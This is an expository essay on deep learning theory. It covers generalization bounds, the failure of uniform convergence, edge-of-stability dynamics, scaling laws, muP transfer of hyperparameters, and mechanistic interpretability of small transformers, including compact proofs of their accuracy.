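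The argument applies to the VC dimension, the Rademacher complexity, and uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change a learner's predictions in the worst case. The experiment comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity directly.

Training does not restrict a network to a small, simple subset of the functions its architecture allows. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if it did, no function in that subset could fit random labels, and the training error on them would have been high.

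In most cases, the explanation still fails when regularization is taken into account. With dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), Inception V3 fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels. On the true labels, removing every regularizer lowered its test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is still far above chance. Zhang and colleagues report one exception, the small AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit random labels. Regularization might limit what that network can learn.

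The kernel theory of infinitely wide networks passes this test because its error formula contains the coefficients of the target function and treats random labels as noise. Zhang and colleagues also found that kernel regression with no ridge reached 1.2% error on MNIST, which fits Andrew Gordon Wilson's later argument that deep networks are not special. The solution's norm, the overall size of its weights, did not predict its error. When they preprocessed the images, the norm rose from about 220 to 390 while the error fell by half.

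The result also depends on how the network learns. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, study methods that first learn a representation of the images without using labels and then fit a simple classifier to it. If they corrupt some of the labels, training accuracy falls along with test accuracy, since the simple classifier cannot memorize the wrong ones. To bound the gap, they train with 5% of the labels corrupted and measure accuracy against the original, correct labels throughout. The gap between training and test accuracy is then at most the sum of

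- the training accuracy lost by adding the corrupted labels,
- the difference between accuracy on the whole corrupted training set and accuracy on just the examples with corrupted labels, and
- the difference between accuracy on those examples and accuracy on new ones, or zero if that is negative.

The inequality follows by arithmetic, because the intermediate accuracies cancel. In practice, most of the gap comes from the second item, memorization, and the number of bits needed to describe the simple classifier limits its size. The resulting bounds are non-vacuous for many classifiers on CIFAR-10. However, Bansal and colleagues assume, based on experiments, that the other two items are small, and their bound does not cover the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, which learned everything from labels.

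### Bounds that grow with more data

Zhang's argument leaves room for measures that depend on the trained weights, since those differ between true and random labels. By 2018 several groups had proved bounds of this kind. Leaving out factors for the size of the inputs and the network, a typical one has the form

gap ≤ (stretch × distance) / (margin × √n)

Each layer's weights can lengthen its input by at most some factor, and the stretch is the product of these maximum factors over all layers. The distance is how far training moved the weights from their random starting values. The margin is how much the output for the correct class exceeds the highest output for a wrong one.

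Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change with the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks on varying numbers n of MNIST digits, updating the weights after each example, and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as n^(−0.43). But the distance grew at least as fast as n^0.4 and the stretch grew roughly in proportion to n. Together they outweighed the √n in the denominator, so the bounds rose as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, test error falls to less than a third while the bound becomes 6.6 times as large.

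Better constants can't fix a bound that grows with the number of training examples, n, though theorists often blame loose constants when a bound is vacuous. Even the older bounds based on counting parameters shrink as 1/√n, so the newer measures, introduced to tighten them, made the dependence on n worse.

The size of this failure depends on the batch size, the number of examples that training uses for each update. With batches of 32, the same bounds fell as n^(−0.23), so norm-based bounds do not always grow with data. But test error still fell much faster, as n^(−0.44).

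Nagarajan and Kolter list five requirements for a bound that explains generalization:

- It is small, or at least less than 1.
- It changes with width and depth in the same way as the actual error.
- It applies to the network that training produced, without modification or explicit regularization.
- It grows with the share of random labels.
- It shrinks with the number of examples at the same rate as the actual error.

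They knew of no bound in 2019 that met all five.

### A proof that uniform convergence can fail

The norm-based bounds all rely on uniform convergence, which means that training error and test error are close for every function in a collection at once. A theorist can therefore use these bounds without knowing which function training will produce. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case in which uniform convergence fails no matter how the collection is restricted. Their case uses only a linear classifier, which classifies by the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs.

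1. Each input has a short part and a long part. The short part carries the signal and points one way for the label +1 and the opposite way for −1. The long part has D coordinates of pure noise, drawn from a bell curve, with a squared length of about 32.
2. The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step on n examples. The weights on the short part line up with the signal. The weights on the long part become the sum of all the training examples' noise, each multiplied by its label.
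3. For a new input, the signal contributes 4 in the correct direction. The new noise is unrelated to the memorized noise, so it contributes only about 32√(n/D) in a random direction. With n = 100 and D = 1,000,000 this is 0.32, and the classifier is almost always right.
4. For a training input, the weights contain that input's own noise, which contributes another 32 in the correct direction. The total is about 36, so the training error is zero.
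5. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training input, and keep the signal and the label. The memorized noise contributes −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong.

The flipped dataset is exactly as probable as the original, because a bell curve centred on zero is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may exclude an unlucky fraction of up to δ of all possible datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. At most another δ of datasets have flipped versions that are excluded. If δ is at most 1/4, at least half of all datasets therefore remain with neither version excluded. On at least one of these, training goes as described above and produces a classifier with a test error of at most some tiny ε and an error of 1 on the flipped dataset. The bound has to cover this difference, so it is at least 1 − ε, even if the collection contains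 only classifiers that training produces and that all generalize well.

To see the same effect in a neural network, Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes of points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to tell the classes apart, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training points. Then they moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and switched its label. The altered set is also a typical sample from the same source, yet the network misclassified every point in it, even with as many as 60,000 points. Around each training point, the network's decision boundary bulges so far that the nearest part of the other sphere falls on the wrong side. Near a new random point, the boundary usually lies between the spheres, which is correct.

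The theorem covers less than its reputation suggests. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that uniform convergence fails for the linear classifier and for an infinitely wide network with exponential units and a fixed hidden layer. For the ReLU network, they measured the 0% score rather than deriving it. They only conjecture that networks trained on ordinary data behave similarly, with a boundary that is simple at large scale and irregular close to the training points. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats the caveat that uniform convergence may still work for training with explicit regularization. It also notes that the result does not contradict classical theorems about which problems are learnable, because learnability is stricter and can fail even when an algorithm generalizes well on simple data.

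The theorem also covers only two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions. In the construction, the classifier does badly on the flipped sample and well on new data, which is the reverse of overfitting, so the argument does not apply to a bound that limits only how far test error can exceed training error. Nagarajan and Kolter respond that existing proof techniques are hard to make purely one-sided, and show that PAC-Bayes bounds, a family usually stated in one-sided form, also become nearly vacuous in their examples.

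Step 3, however, derives the linear classifier's success directly, by calculating what the learned weights do to a typical new input. Uniform convergence fails to explain this success because it also requires the classifier to do well on samples chosen based on the noise it memorized. An explanation of generalization may therefore have to concern the function that training finds and the inputs that function is likely to receive, as the derivations from infinite width do.

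### Tracking generalization when one choice changes

Even a vacuous bound might contain the quantity that explains generalization, in which case networks with a lower value of it should generalize better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 proposed measures this way. They varied seven training choices, including depth, width, batch size and learning rate, with three values of each. This gave 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second dataset of house numbers brought the total above 10,000. They trained the networks to nearly the same low loss so that a measure could not predict generalization just by reflecting how well each network fit the training data.

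A measure scores 1 if it ranks every pair of networks correctly, −1 if it ranks every pair backwards, and about 0 if it ranks them at random. A score over the whole pool can be misleading, because in these experiments a measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would score 0.362 despite carrying no information about the other six choices. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one choice, and averaged the results over all seven choices. The depth-tracking measure would score 0.11 on this average.

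The bound based on the product of the layers' stretch factors scored −0.434 when the researchers varied one choice at a time. Its score was negative for each of the seven choices, so on average the networks the bound rated as more complex generalized better. The number of parameters scored −0.154. The best results came from sharpness measures, which track how easily small changes to the weights raise the training loss. One version, which scales each change to the size of the weight, scored 0.516.

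Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues object that averages hide failures (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). A theory that predicts the effect of changing depth should do so both from two layers to three and from four to five. They tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million comparisons between networks that differed in a single choice, and recorded each measure's worst result. Every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction. Most did well when only the amount of training data changed, but nearly all had trouble with depth. The researchers could conclude little about width, because widening these already overparameterized networks barely changed their error. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

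This standard is severe because a single bad setting among hundreds disqualifies a measure. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have a limited scope, and they use the failures to find those limits. For example, one of the sharpness measures failed when depth varied, but mostly on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. Its supporters could fairly claim that it works elsewhere, but they would have to specify in advance where.

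Dziugaite and colleagues also show why a correct bound can contain a quantity that has no effect on the error. For a linear classifier that separates its training data by the widest possible margin, one valid bound depends on the length of the weight vector. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes the vector ten times longer but changes none of the classifications. The length was informative only because of how the data and the training rule produced it, so the bound does not show that short weight vectors cause low error.

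### Whether a tight bound explains or only certifies

Some later bounds are far from vacuous. A PAC-Bayes bound compares two probability distributions over the weights, one that the theorist fixes before seeing the data and one centred on the trained weights. It replaces ln|H| with the divergence between them, which is roughly how much information training added. Dziugaite and Roy used this approach in 2017 to get a non-vacuous bound for small networks on MNIST, although the bound applied to networks with randomly perturbed weights.

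Compression gives a similar result. If someone can compress a trained network to b bits, the bound for files of b bits applies to the compressed version. Compressed size passes the random-label test because random labels do not compress. Recording random labels from ten classes for 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes, so any file that reproduces all those labels must be about that long. The last term of the bound is then 1.07, which makes the guarantee vacuous, as it should be. With true labels, a much shorter file may be enough.

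*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks of practical size, but called them far from tight. It estimated that the bound would be sharp if an ImageNet network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy could be compressed to 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size its method achieved. The formula for finite collections confirms this. It limits the error to about 36% at 30 kilobytes, compared with an actual error of 30%, but the limit rises above 90% at 300 kilobytes.

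Compression methods then improved. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reports that by 2022 one of them had bounded the ImageNet error of the MobileViT network at 40.9%. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extended the approach to language models, counting each document as one example. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), this required compressing the models so severely that they wrote poor text, which made it unclear what the bounds showed about good models. The 2024 paper instead counts each token, or word fragment, as an example. This gives it far more examples, and it obtains non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

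*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) claims that compression alone can explain many of the generalization properties of networks, but a tight bound is not enough to establish this. With 10,000 held-out images, an engineer can bound a network's error to within about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is much tighter than any of these results. As Dziugaite and colleagues point out, such a bound is precise but does not explain why the network generalizes.

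A compression bound uses only the training data, and it identifies a property, short description length, that separates networks that learned a pattern from those that memorized labels. But *Position* (2025) argues that a tight bound need not identify the right cause, and that compression bounds may reflect the compression scheme more than the network. It also finds that the complexity term in these bounds stays flat as the training set grows. The bound therefore improves with more data mainly because its formula divides by the number of training examples, regardless of what the network learned from the extra ones.

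In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, setting the noise weights to zero keeps the classifier's error low and gives it a good bound, because it now has very few parameters. But no uniform convergence bound can extend that guarantee to the original classifier. They suggest that compression and random perturbation may work in the same way, by removing irregularities in the original network. The 2025 work on unmodified networks tries to avoid this problem by bounding the error of the trained network itself.

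A bound of this kind also starts from a trained network and its measured training error. It can certify that the network will do well on new data, but it assumes that training found compressible weights that fit the data, which a first-principles explanation would have to derive.

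## Predictions made in advance and results engineers can use

Many critics of deep learning theory want correct predictions about networks that nobody has checked yet, rather than certificates for networks that already exist. Such predictions can't be adjusted to fit the results, and engineers who trust them can skip some expensive experiments.

### What the critics ask for

Hoogland (2023) dismissed most of the field in the LessWrong post *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* and argued that singular learning theory was the most likely route to a real theory. Ege Erdil commented that he was looking forward to concrete out-of-sample predictions from any theory of deep learning. He said theories had so far mostly supplied "ex-post rationalizations of properties that have already been observed in practice", which are easy to produce informally.

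Another commenter, interstice, replied to Hoogland that the "gold standard" is "actually being able to predict non-trivial properties of real networks". Interstice thought singular learning theory did not yet meet this standard and was further from it than the neural tangent kernel, which Hoogland had derided. Hoogland agreed that he had not yet presented enough evidence.

Erdil cares whether the theorist already knew the result, and interstice cares whether the result concerns real networks. A theory can meet one standard and fail the other. A formula that reproduces the known error of a real network fails Erdil's, while a surprising theorem about a toy model, confirmed only on that model, fails interstice's.

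### Edge of stability: the threshold

The simplest loss with a minimum is L(x) = ½Sx², where S is the curvature. Its slope at x is Sx, so a step of gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηSxₜ = (1 − ηS) xₜ

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so every step crosses the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5 and the distance halves at every step. At 210, the factor is −1.1 and the distance grows 117-fold in 50 steps.

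The curvature of a network's loss varies with direction in parameter space. Sharpness here means the largest of these curvatures, a narrower meaning than in the tests of generalization measures. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges if the curvature in even one direction exceeds 2/η. Traditional analyses therefore assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training.

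Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness during full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set. The sharpness kept rising as long as it was below the threshold, a pattern they called progressive sharpening. In a VGG, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with infinitesimally small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping that network below the threshold throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009.

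They then trained a small network on 5,000 images with η = 0.01. Its sharpness climbed to 2/η = 200. The weights began to swing back and forth increasingly widely along the sharpest direction, just as on the quadratic, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. The loss then went back to falling, unevenly, whereas on a quadratic the swings would have kept growing. In runs like this one, the sharpness stayed at 2/η or just above it for the rest of training. In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, and the sharpness immediately began to rise again until it reached the new threshold of 300.

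The value 2/η comes from first principles and contains no fitted constant. But the quadratic calculation predicts divergence, so researchers had to discover by measurement that networks drift to this value and stay there. Wu and co-workers noticed in 2018 that the final sharpness was close to 2/η. Jastrzębski and co-workers came closest to an advance prediction in 2020, when they conjectured the general pattern. They extrapolated it from experiments with stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step, and did not derive it.

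Theory did better in other cases. Gradient descent with momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, and the quadratic calculation gives a threshold of (2 + 2β)/η, or 380 for η = 0.01 and β = 0.9. For Nesterov's variant of momentum, the threshold is (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η), or about 136. Cohen and colleagues tried several values of β with each method, and every time the sharpness rose to the calculated value and levelled off. They also checked a consequence of the lazy limit, in which the curvature hardly changes and there should be no sharpening, and found that wider networks did sharpen less.

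### Edge of stability: the explanation

Explanations of the plateau came afterwards. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a simple function on which gradient descent behaves the same way, and proved for a large region around the minimum why it ends with a sharpness close to 2/η. Their proof is rigorous, but it explains behaviour that was already known, in a function they designed to show it.

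Damian and co-workers found a mechanism that applies to losses in general. Suppose the weights are displaced by x from the middle of their swing w̄, along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The term xSu pushes the weights back across the valley. It changes sign with x, so it averages out over a full swing. The last term, which textbook analyses leave out, contains x² and doesn't change sign. It is proportional to the gradient of the sharpness, so a downhill step on the loss is also a small downhill step on the sharpness. Large swings therefore reduce the sharpness until it falls below 2/η, and then the swings shrink.

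Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this mechanism into a theory that yields numbers. They average over the swings and follow only the middle of the path:

dw/dt = −η (∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here σ² is the average of x². To find it, they require the sharpness to stay at 2/η once it gets there. This means that the downward push from the swings must exactly cancel the tendency to sharpen, and only one value does this:

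σ² = 2 (−∇L · ∇S) / |∇S|²

Suppose −∇L · ∇S is 0.5 and |∇S|² is 10,000. Then σ² is 0.0001, and the weights typically swing about 0.01 to either side. With a sharpness of 200, the swings add ½ × 200 × 0.0001 = 0.01 to the average loss. This is how far the theory predicts the observed loss curve will lie above the loss in the middle of the valley.

The researchers assumed the plateau in this calculation based on measurements, although Damian and co-workers had proved something close to it under certain conditions. They derived the size of the swings, the long-term path of the weights and the smoothed loss curve without fitting them to the run. Cohen and colleagues compared these results with real runs on six architectures, including a transformer, and found close agreement. The usual smooth approximation, which ignores the swings, drifted away from the real path as soon as training reached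 the threshold.

The same method gave results about RMSProp, an optimizer that divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. In a simplified version with one step size for all parameters, the calculation gives an actual step size of 2/S at the edge of stability, whatever learning rate the engineer sets. The learning rate only controls how strongly the swings push the weights toward flatter regions. Raising it should therefore often slow training at first and speed it up later, because flatter regions allow larger steps. Cohen and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared two learning rates with a version of the flow that had no push toward flatness. That version fell behind over the long run. This result comes closer to what Erdil asked for than the plateau does, because the calculation was not built to reproduce the pattern.

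The theory still has large gaps. It covers only full-batch training, which practitioners almost never use. The tests used small networks because the averaged path takes a lot of computation to calculate, and the theory's predictions become less accurate at large learning rates. Errors also build up more often with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, than with squared error. The theory also assumes the tendency to sharpen without explaining it. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists can prove that sharpening occurs in deep linear networks but have no quantitative explanation for realistic ones.

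### Scaling laws: fitted and derived exponents

The most successful advance predictions in deep learning come from curves that nobody has derived. A scaling law has the form

L(N) = (c/N)^α

where L is the loss on new data, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants. Kaplan and co-workers fitted such laws to language models in 2020 and found α to be about 0.076 for the number of parameters. With that exponent, a network with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 16% lower. An engineer can fit the curve to cheap runs and read off the loss of an expensive one before starting it.

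These forecasts are out-of-sample and concern real networks, so they meet both of the commenters' demands without explaining anything. An advance prediction is therefore not enough to make a first-principles explanation. A fitted law also doesn't indicate where it will fail. The 2020 fits implied that engineers should use most of any extra computation for a larger network, but in 2022 Hoffmann and co-workers fitted new runs and concluded that the network and its training data should grow in equal proportion.

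Theorists can use the kernel theory of lazy networks to derive the exponent that relates error to the amount of data. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall off as a power of their rank, kernel regression with n examples learns roughly the first n eigenfunctions and misses the rest. Suppose the target's power in the i-th eigenfunction is proportional to i^(−b), with b greater than 1. The missed power is the sum of i^(−b) over all i beyond n, which is proportional to n^(−(b−1)). The error shrinks at this rate as long as the eigenvalues fall quickly enough. If b is 1.2, the exponent is 0.2, and ten times as much data reduces the error by 37%. Theorists can measure b in the data and calculate the exponent without training a network.

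A different derivation starts from the geometry of the data. Suppose the inputs lie near a surface with d dimensions, and a network with N parameters divides this surface into about N patches. Each patch is then about N^(−1/d) wide. A straight-line approximation within a patch is off by roughly the square of the patch's width, so the squared error falls as N^(−4/d). With d = 40, it falls as N^(−0.1).

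Both arguments produce a power law, so finding one in an experiment does not favour either of them. The kernel argument also assumes a power law in the data and does not explain why the data have one. Only the value of the exponent can distinguish the theories, and this requires measuring b or d independently. Simon and colleagues therefore call predicting the exponents from first principles "a decisive test" of any theory of scaling. They add that the observed values don't look like simple fractions, which counts against the most elementary derivations.

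No theory has passed this test yet. Simon and colleagues cite recent progress by Cagnetta and co-workers (2026), who start from statistics of the data. Other work from 2026 suggests that the exponents may also depend on the architecture and the optimizer. If so, a theory based on data statistics alone can at best predict the exponent for one way of training. The kernel derivation already has this limitation, since it covers only lazy training.

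### Carrying settings from small networks to large ones

The best learning rate for a small network is usually too high for a large one, because a training step changes a hidden unit more when the unit has more inputs. If a unit has N inputs, each of size about 1, its random starting weights are about 1/√N in size, so the contributions mostly cancel and their sum stays near 1. The Adam optimizer then moves every weight by about the learning rate η per step, regardless of the size of its gradient. These movements all push the unit the same way, so they add up instead of canceling, and the unit changes by about ηN.

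At η = 0.001 and a width of 256, the unit's value changes by about 0.26 per step. At a width of 8,192 it changes by about 8, which is far larger than the value the unit computed before. To keep the change at 0.26, the engineer has to divide the learning rate by 32. The count is different for the first layer, because its number of inputs doesn't grow, and the last layer has to start from smaller weights.

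Maximal-update parametrization, or μP, is the full set of such rules. Each setting is a constant multiplied by a power of the width, for example η = η₀ × widthᶜ, where the power c depends on the type of layer. Yang and Hu derived the powers in 2021 by asking which choices give sensible training at infinite width. Simon and colleagues summarize that if training neither diverges nor leaves the network unchanged, the choice leads to either lazy training or feature learning. μP is the choice that leads to feature learning, and it is the deep-network version of the mean-field limit.

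If training approaches a fixed limit as the width grows, the best value of η₀ should approach a fixed value too, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one. Yang and co-workers tested this in 2022 by tuning a language model with 40 million parameters and using the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much computation as the training run. In transformers of different widths trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the best learning rate fell with width under the standard rules but stayed almost constant under μP.

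Of the three cases, μP fits the critics' demands best. Theorists derived the scaling first, the result concerned real networks, and it saved money. But transfer worked better than the theory guarantees. The limit implies that the best settings eventually stop changing as the network widens, but transfer is useful only if they stop changing at widths that are cheap to train. Simon and colleagues say that the theory does not fully explain why this happens at such small widths. Papers from 2024 and 2025 give evidence that a few statistics of the network stabilize quickly as it widens and approximately determine the best settings. Other theorists have extended the method to depth.

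Theory has had a similar, smaller success with batch size. Engineers had a rule of thumb to double the learning rate when they doubled the batch size, and theorists later explained it by treating the randomness of the batches as continuous noise. That explanation was a retrodiction, but in 2022 Malladi and co-workers applied the same approach to adaptive optimizers such as Adam and derived a new rule, that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size.

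### Chan's criticism and his partial retraction

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the paper by Simon and colleagues in *Quick paper review* (2026). He complains that learning mechanics has mainly been used to produce more learning mechanics, which explains known phenomena after the fact. He finds the practical applications weak for a paper with such a confident title. μP is the notable exception, but he says engineers could also find it empirically or derive it heuristically from toy models. Deep learning engineers have told him that academic theories of this kind have not been useful for large language models.

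In a reply to a commenter, Chan argues that toy models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, have been more productive than all of deep learning theory, with far less mathematics. These models led to tools for reading a network's internal states, and at least one leading AI company uses versions of these tools in production.

His complaint about retrodiction fits the history of edge of stability and most of the work on scaling exponents. He overlooks the later results on RMSProp, though engineers may have little use for those. His point about heuristics is weaker. The argument above about sums that cancel and sums that don't is a heuristic derivation of part of μP, and it starts from the architecture and the learning rule without fitting anything. Its shortness suggests that elaborate mathematics isn't needed, but doesn't make it a worse explanation.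 Newton's derivation of Kepler's third law for a circular orbit is just as short.

Without any training runs, the theory behind μP gives the powers of width that set each layer type's learning rate and starting scale. Engineers could have looked for these powers by measuring the best learning rate at several widths and extrapolating, but they would have had to fit the learning rates and starting scales of all layer types together and check them again for every new architecture.

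Days later, after talking to past collaborators and reading more of the literature, Chan posted a partial retraction saying he had judged the work on infinite width too harshly. He had thought of μP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but learned that it grew out of earlier work at Google Brain on how signals travel through random networks. He came to see it as part of a tradition that had made cumulative progress and falsifiable predictions that held up in practice. He did not withdraw the rest of his criticism, and still considered it far from established that a theory will explain why overparameterized networks generalize, why particular architectures work and which features networks learn.

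How μP was developed does not affect how well supported it is, but it does affect whether we should expect the same methods to produce more results. If a success came from an isolated insight, there is little reason to expect another, whereas a line of work in which each result made the next one possible gives some grounds for optimism. Chan also acknowledged that while μP counts against the view that theory has no practical successes, the lack of other successes supports that view.

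### Whether usefulness is evidence of truth

Like scaling laws, the rule about batch size was useful before anyone could explain it. A theory can also be wrong and still inspire an invention that works, such as a good optimizer. Simon and colleagues list theoretically motivated optimizers among the benefits of theory, but they also say it is fundamentally unclear why some optimizers, including the recent Muon, work better than others.

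A theory can also be accurate but of little direct use. Calculating the averaged path of gradient descent takes far more computation than running gradient descent, and Cohen and colleagues present the calculation as a way to understand optimizers, not to train networks. They hope it will eventually help people design better optimizers.

A theory's usefulness is evidence for a claim when the use depends on that claim and the claim could have turned out false. An engineer who sets the learning rate of a large network from a small one is testing whether the best value of η₀ stays the same at a width nobody has tried. Each success supports that claim, but it supports the rest of the theory much less, because the simple argument about sums gives the same rule for hidden layers as the full analysis of infinite width. To test the full analysis, researchers have to check something that only it implies,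 such as how the features change during training.

By the same reasoning, the lack of interest among the engineers Chan spoke to is only weak evidence that the theories are false. Much of the theory covers full-batch training, fixed features or idealized data, and people who train language models work with none of these. Their experience mainly shows that the theory does not yet apply to the networks they build.

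## Explaining one trained network from its weights

A theory of training can predict how a class of networks will behave without showing how any one of them computes its answers. To explain a single trained network, researchers take its weights as given and try to deduce its behaviour from them. This is less than a full first-principles explanation, because it doesn't explain how the weights arose. Researchers can also study the network empirically, by running it on sample inputs and recording the outputs.

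### A network that adds by rotating

One of the most complete explanations of this kind is of a small transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, giving the remainder after their sum is divided by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorized those pairs early in training. Much later, it quite suddenly began to answer the others correctly, which researchers call grokking.

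They then reverse-engineered the trained network and found that it places numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by adding angles. The angle for the number a is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding, a table that turns each input number into a list of 128 values, supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb.
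2. The attention heads and hidden units combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute a score:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

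For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, each unit is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Their cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and their sines are −0.975 and −0.434. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.222 and a sine of 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975, which correspond to an angle of 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. In step 3, 2 scores 1, while 1 and 3 score 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90. The network would answer 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

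With a modulus of 113 and only one frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answers 0.998. The trained network uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a wrong answer that scores well at one of them usually scores badly at another. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues support this account with four kinds of evidence:

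- Only six of the 56 possible frequencies have any significant strength in the embedding, and the later parts of the network use five of those.
- Sine and cosine waves at the five frequencies reproduce the weights between hidden units and outputs, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of their size. The quantities that these weights read from the hidden units match the cosines and sines of step 2, with over 90% of the variance explained.
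- A simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 hidden units.
- Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raises the loss sharply, while deleting everything except those five lowers it by 70%.

The deletions are the strongest evidence because they change the network instead of just describing it. If the network also relied on some other method, removing everything outside the five frequencies should have hurt it. In a related test, removing only the ten directions in the hidden units that carry the five sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

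The researchers checked most of these claims by running the network on every pair of numbers, and they fitted the strength of each wave to the network's outputs, so this explanation is not deduced purely from the weights. They could test every pair because there are only 12,769, whereas nobody can run a language model on every possible text.

The account explains how the network adds, but not why training found this way of adding. Nanda and colleagues partly credit weight decay, because the trigonometric method works with smaller weights than memorization does. Without weight decay or some other regularization, their networks never went beyond memorizing. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly hypothesizes that only two families of circuits matter for the loss on this task, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. This may explain why a general method replaces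 memorization, but not why training finds this particular one, since others exist. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and co-workers showed that networks can learn a different algorithm for the same task, which they named "pizza", and can even run several algorithms in parallel. Why the network uses these five frequencies also remains unexplained. One success in arithmetic only weakly supports the program-synthesis hypothesis, the conjecture that training finds compact programs in general.

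### Proofs of a network's accuracy

Researchers can describe a mechanism convincingly and still leave out much of what a network does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested explanations by using them to prove how accurate a network is. The team trained 151 small transformers to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

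The network has a single attention head, which gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so in the sequence 7, 40, 12, 41, 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 40 and vastly more than the other two. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

A proof here is a calculation on the weights whose result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. Its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations it needs. The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences. The shortest uses no information about the network and proves only that its accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, knowledge of the mechanism reduces the number of operations needed. Because order hardly matters and the network splits into separate paths, one proof checks only sequences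 with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst-case order. The number of steps grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Even shorter proofs use more of the mechanism.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column measures how much of the network's behaviour the proof treats as unknown. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The next step shortens the proof by another factor of 16 but loses another 25 points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies and found that shorter proofs used more understanding of the mechanism. They also found suggestive evidence that, at a given length, a more faithful account of the mechanism gives a tighter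 bound.

Generalization bounds can be tight without explaining anything, and measuring a proof's length fixes this weakness. The brute-force proof is perfectly tight, but its length shows that it only records what the network does. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can grade any account of a network's mechanism, however researchers arrived at it. An account does not score higher for being easy to read or sounding plausible.

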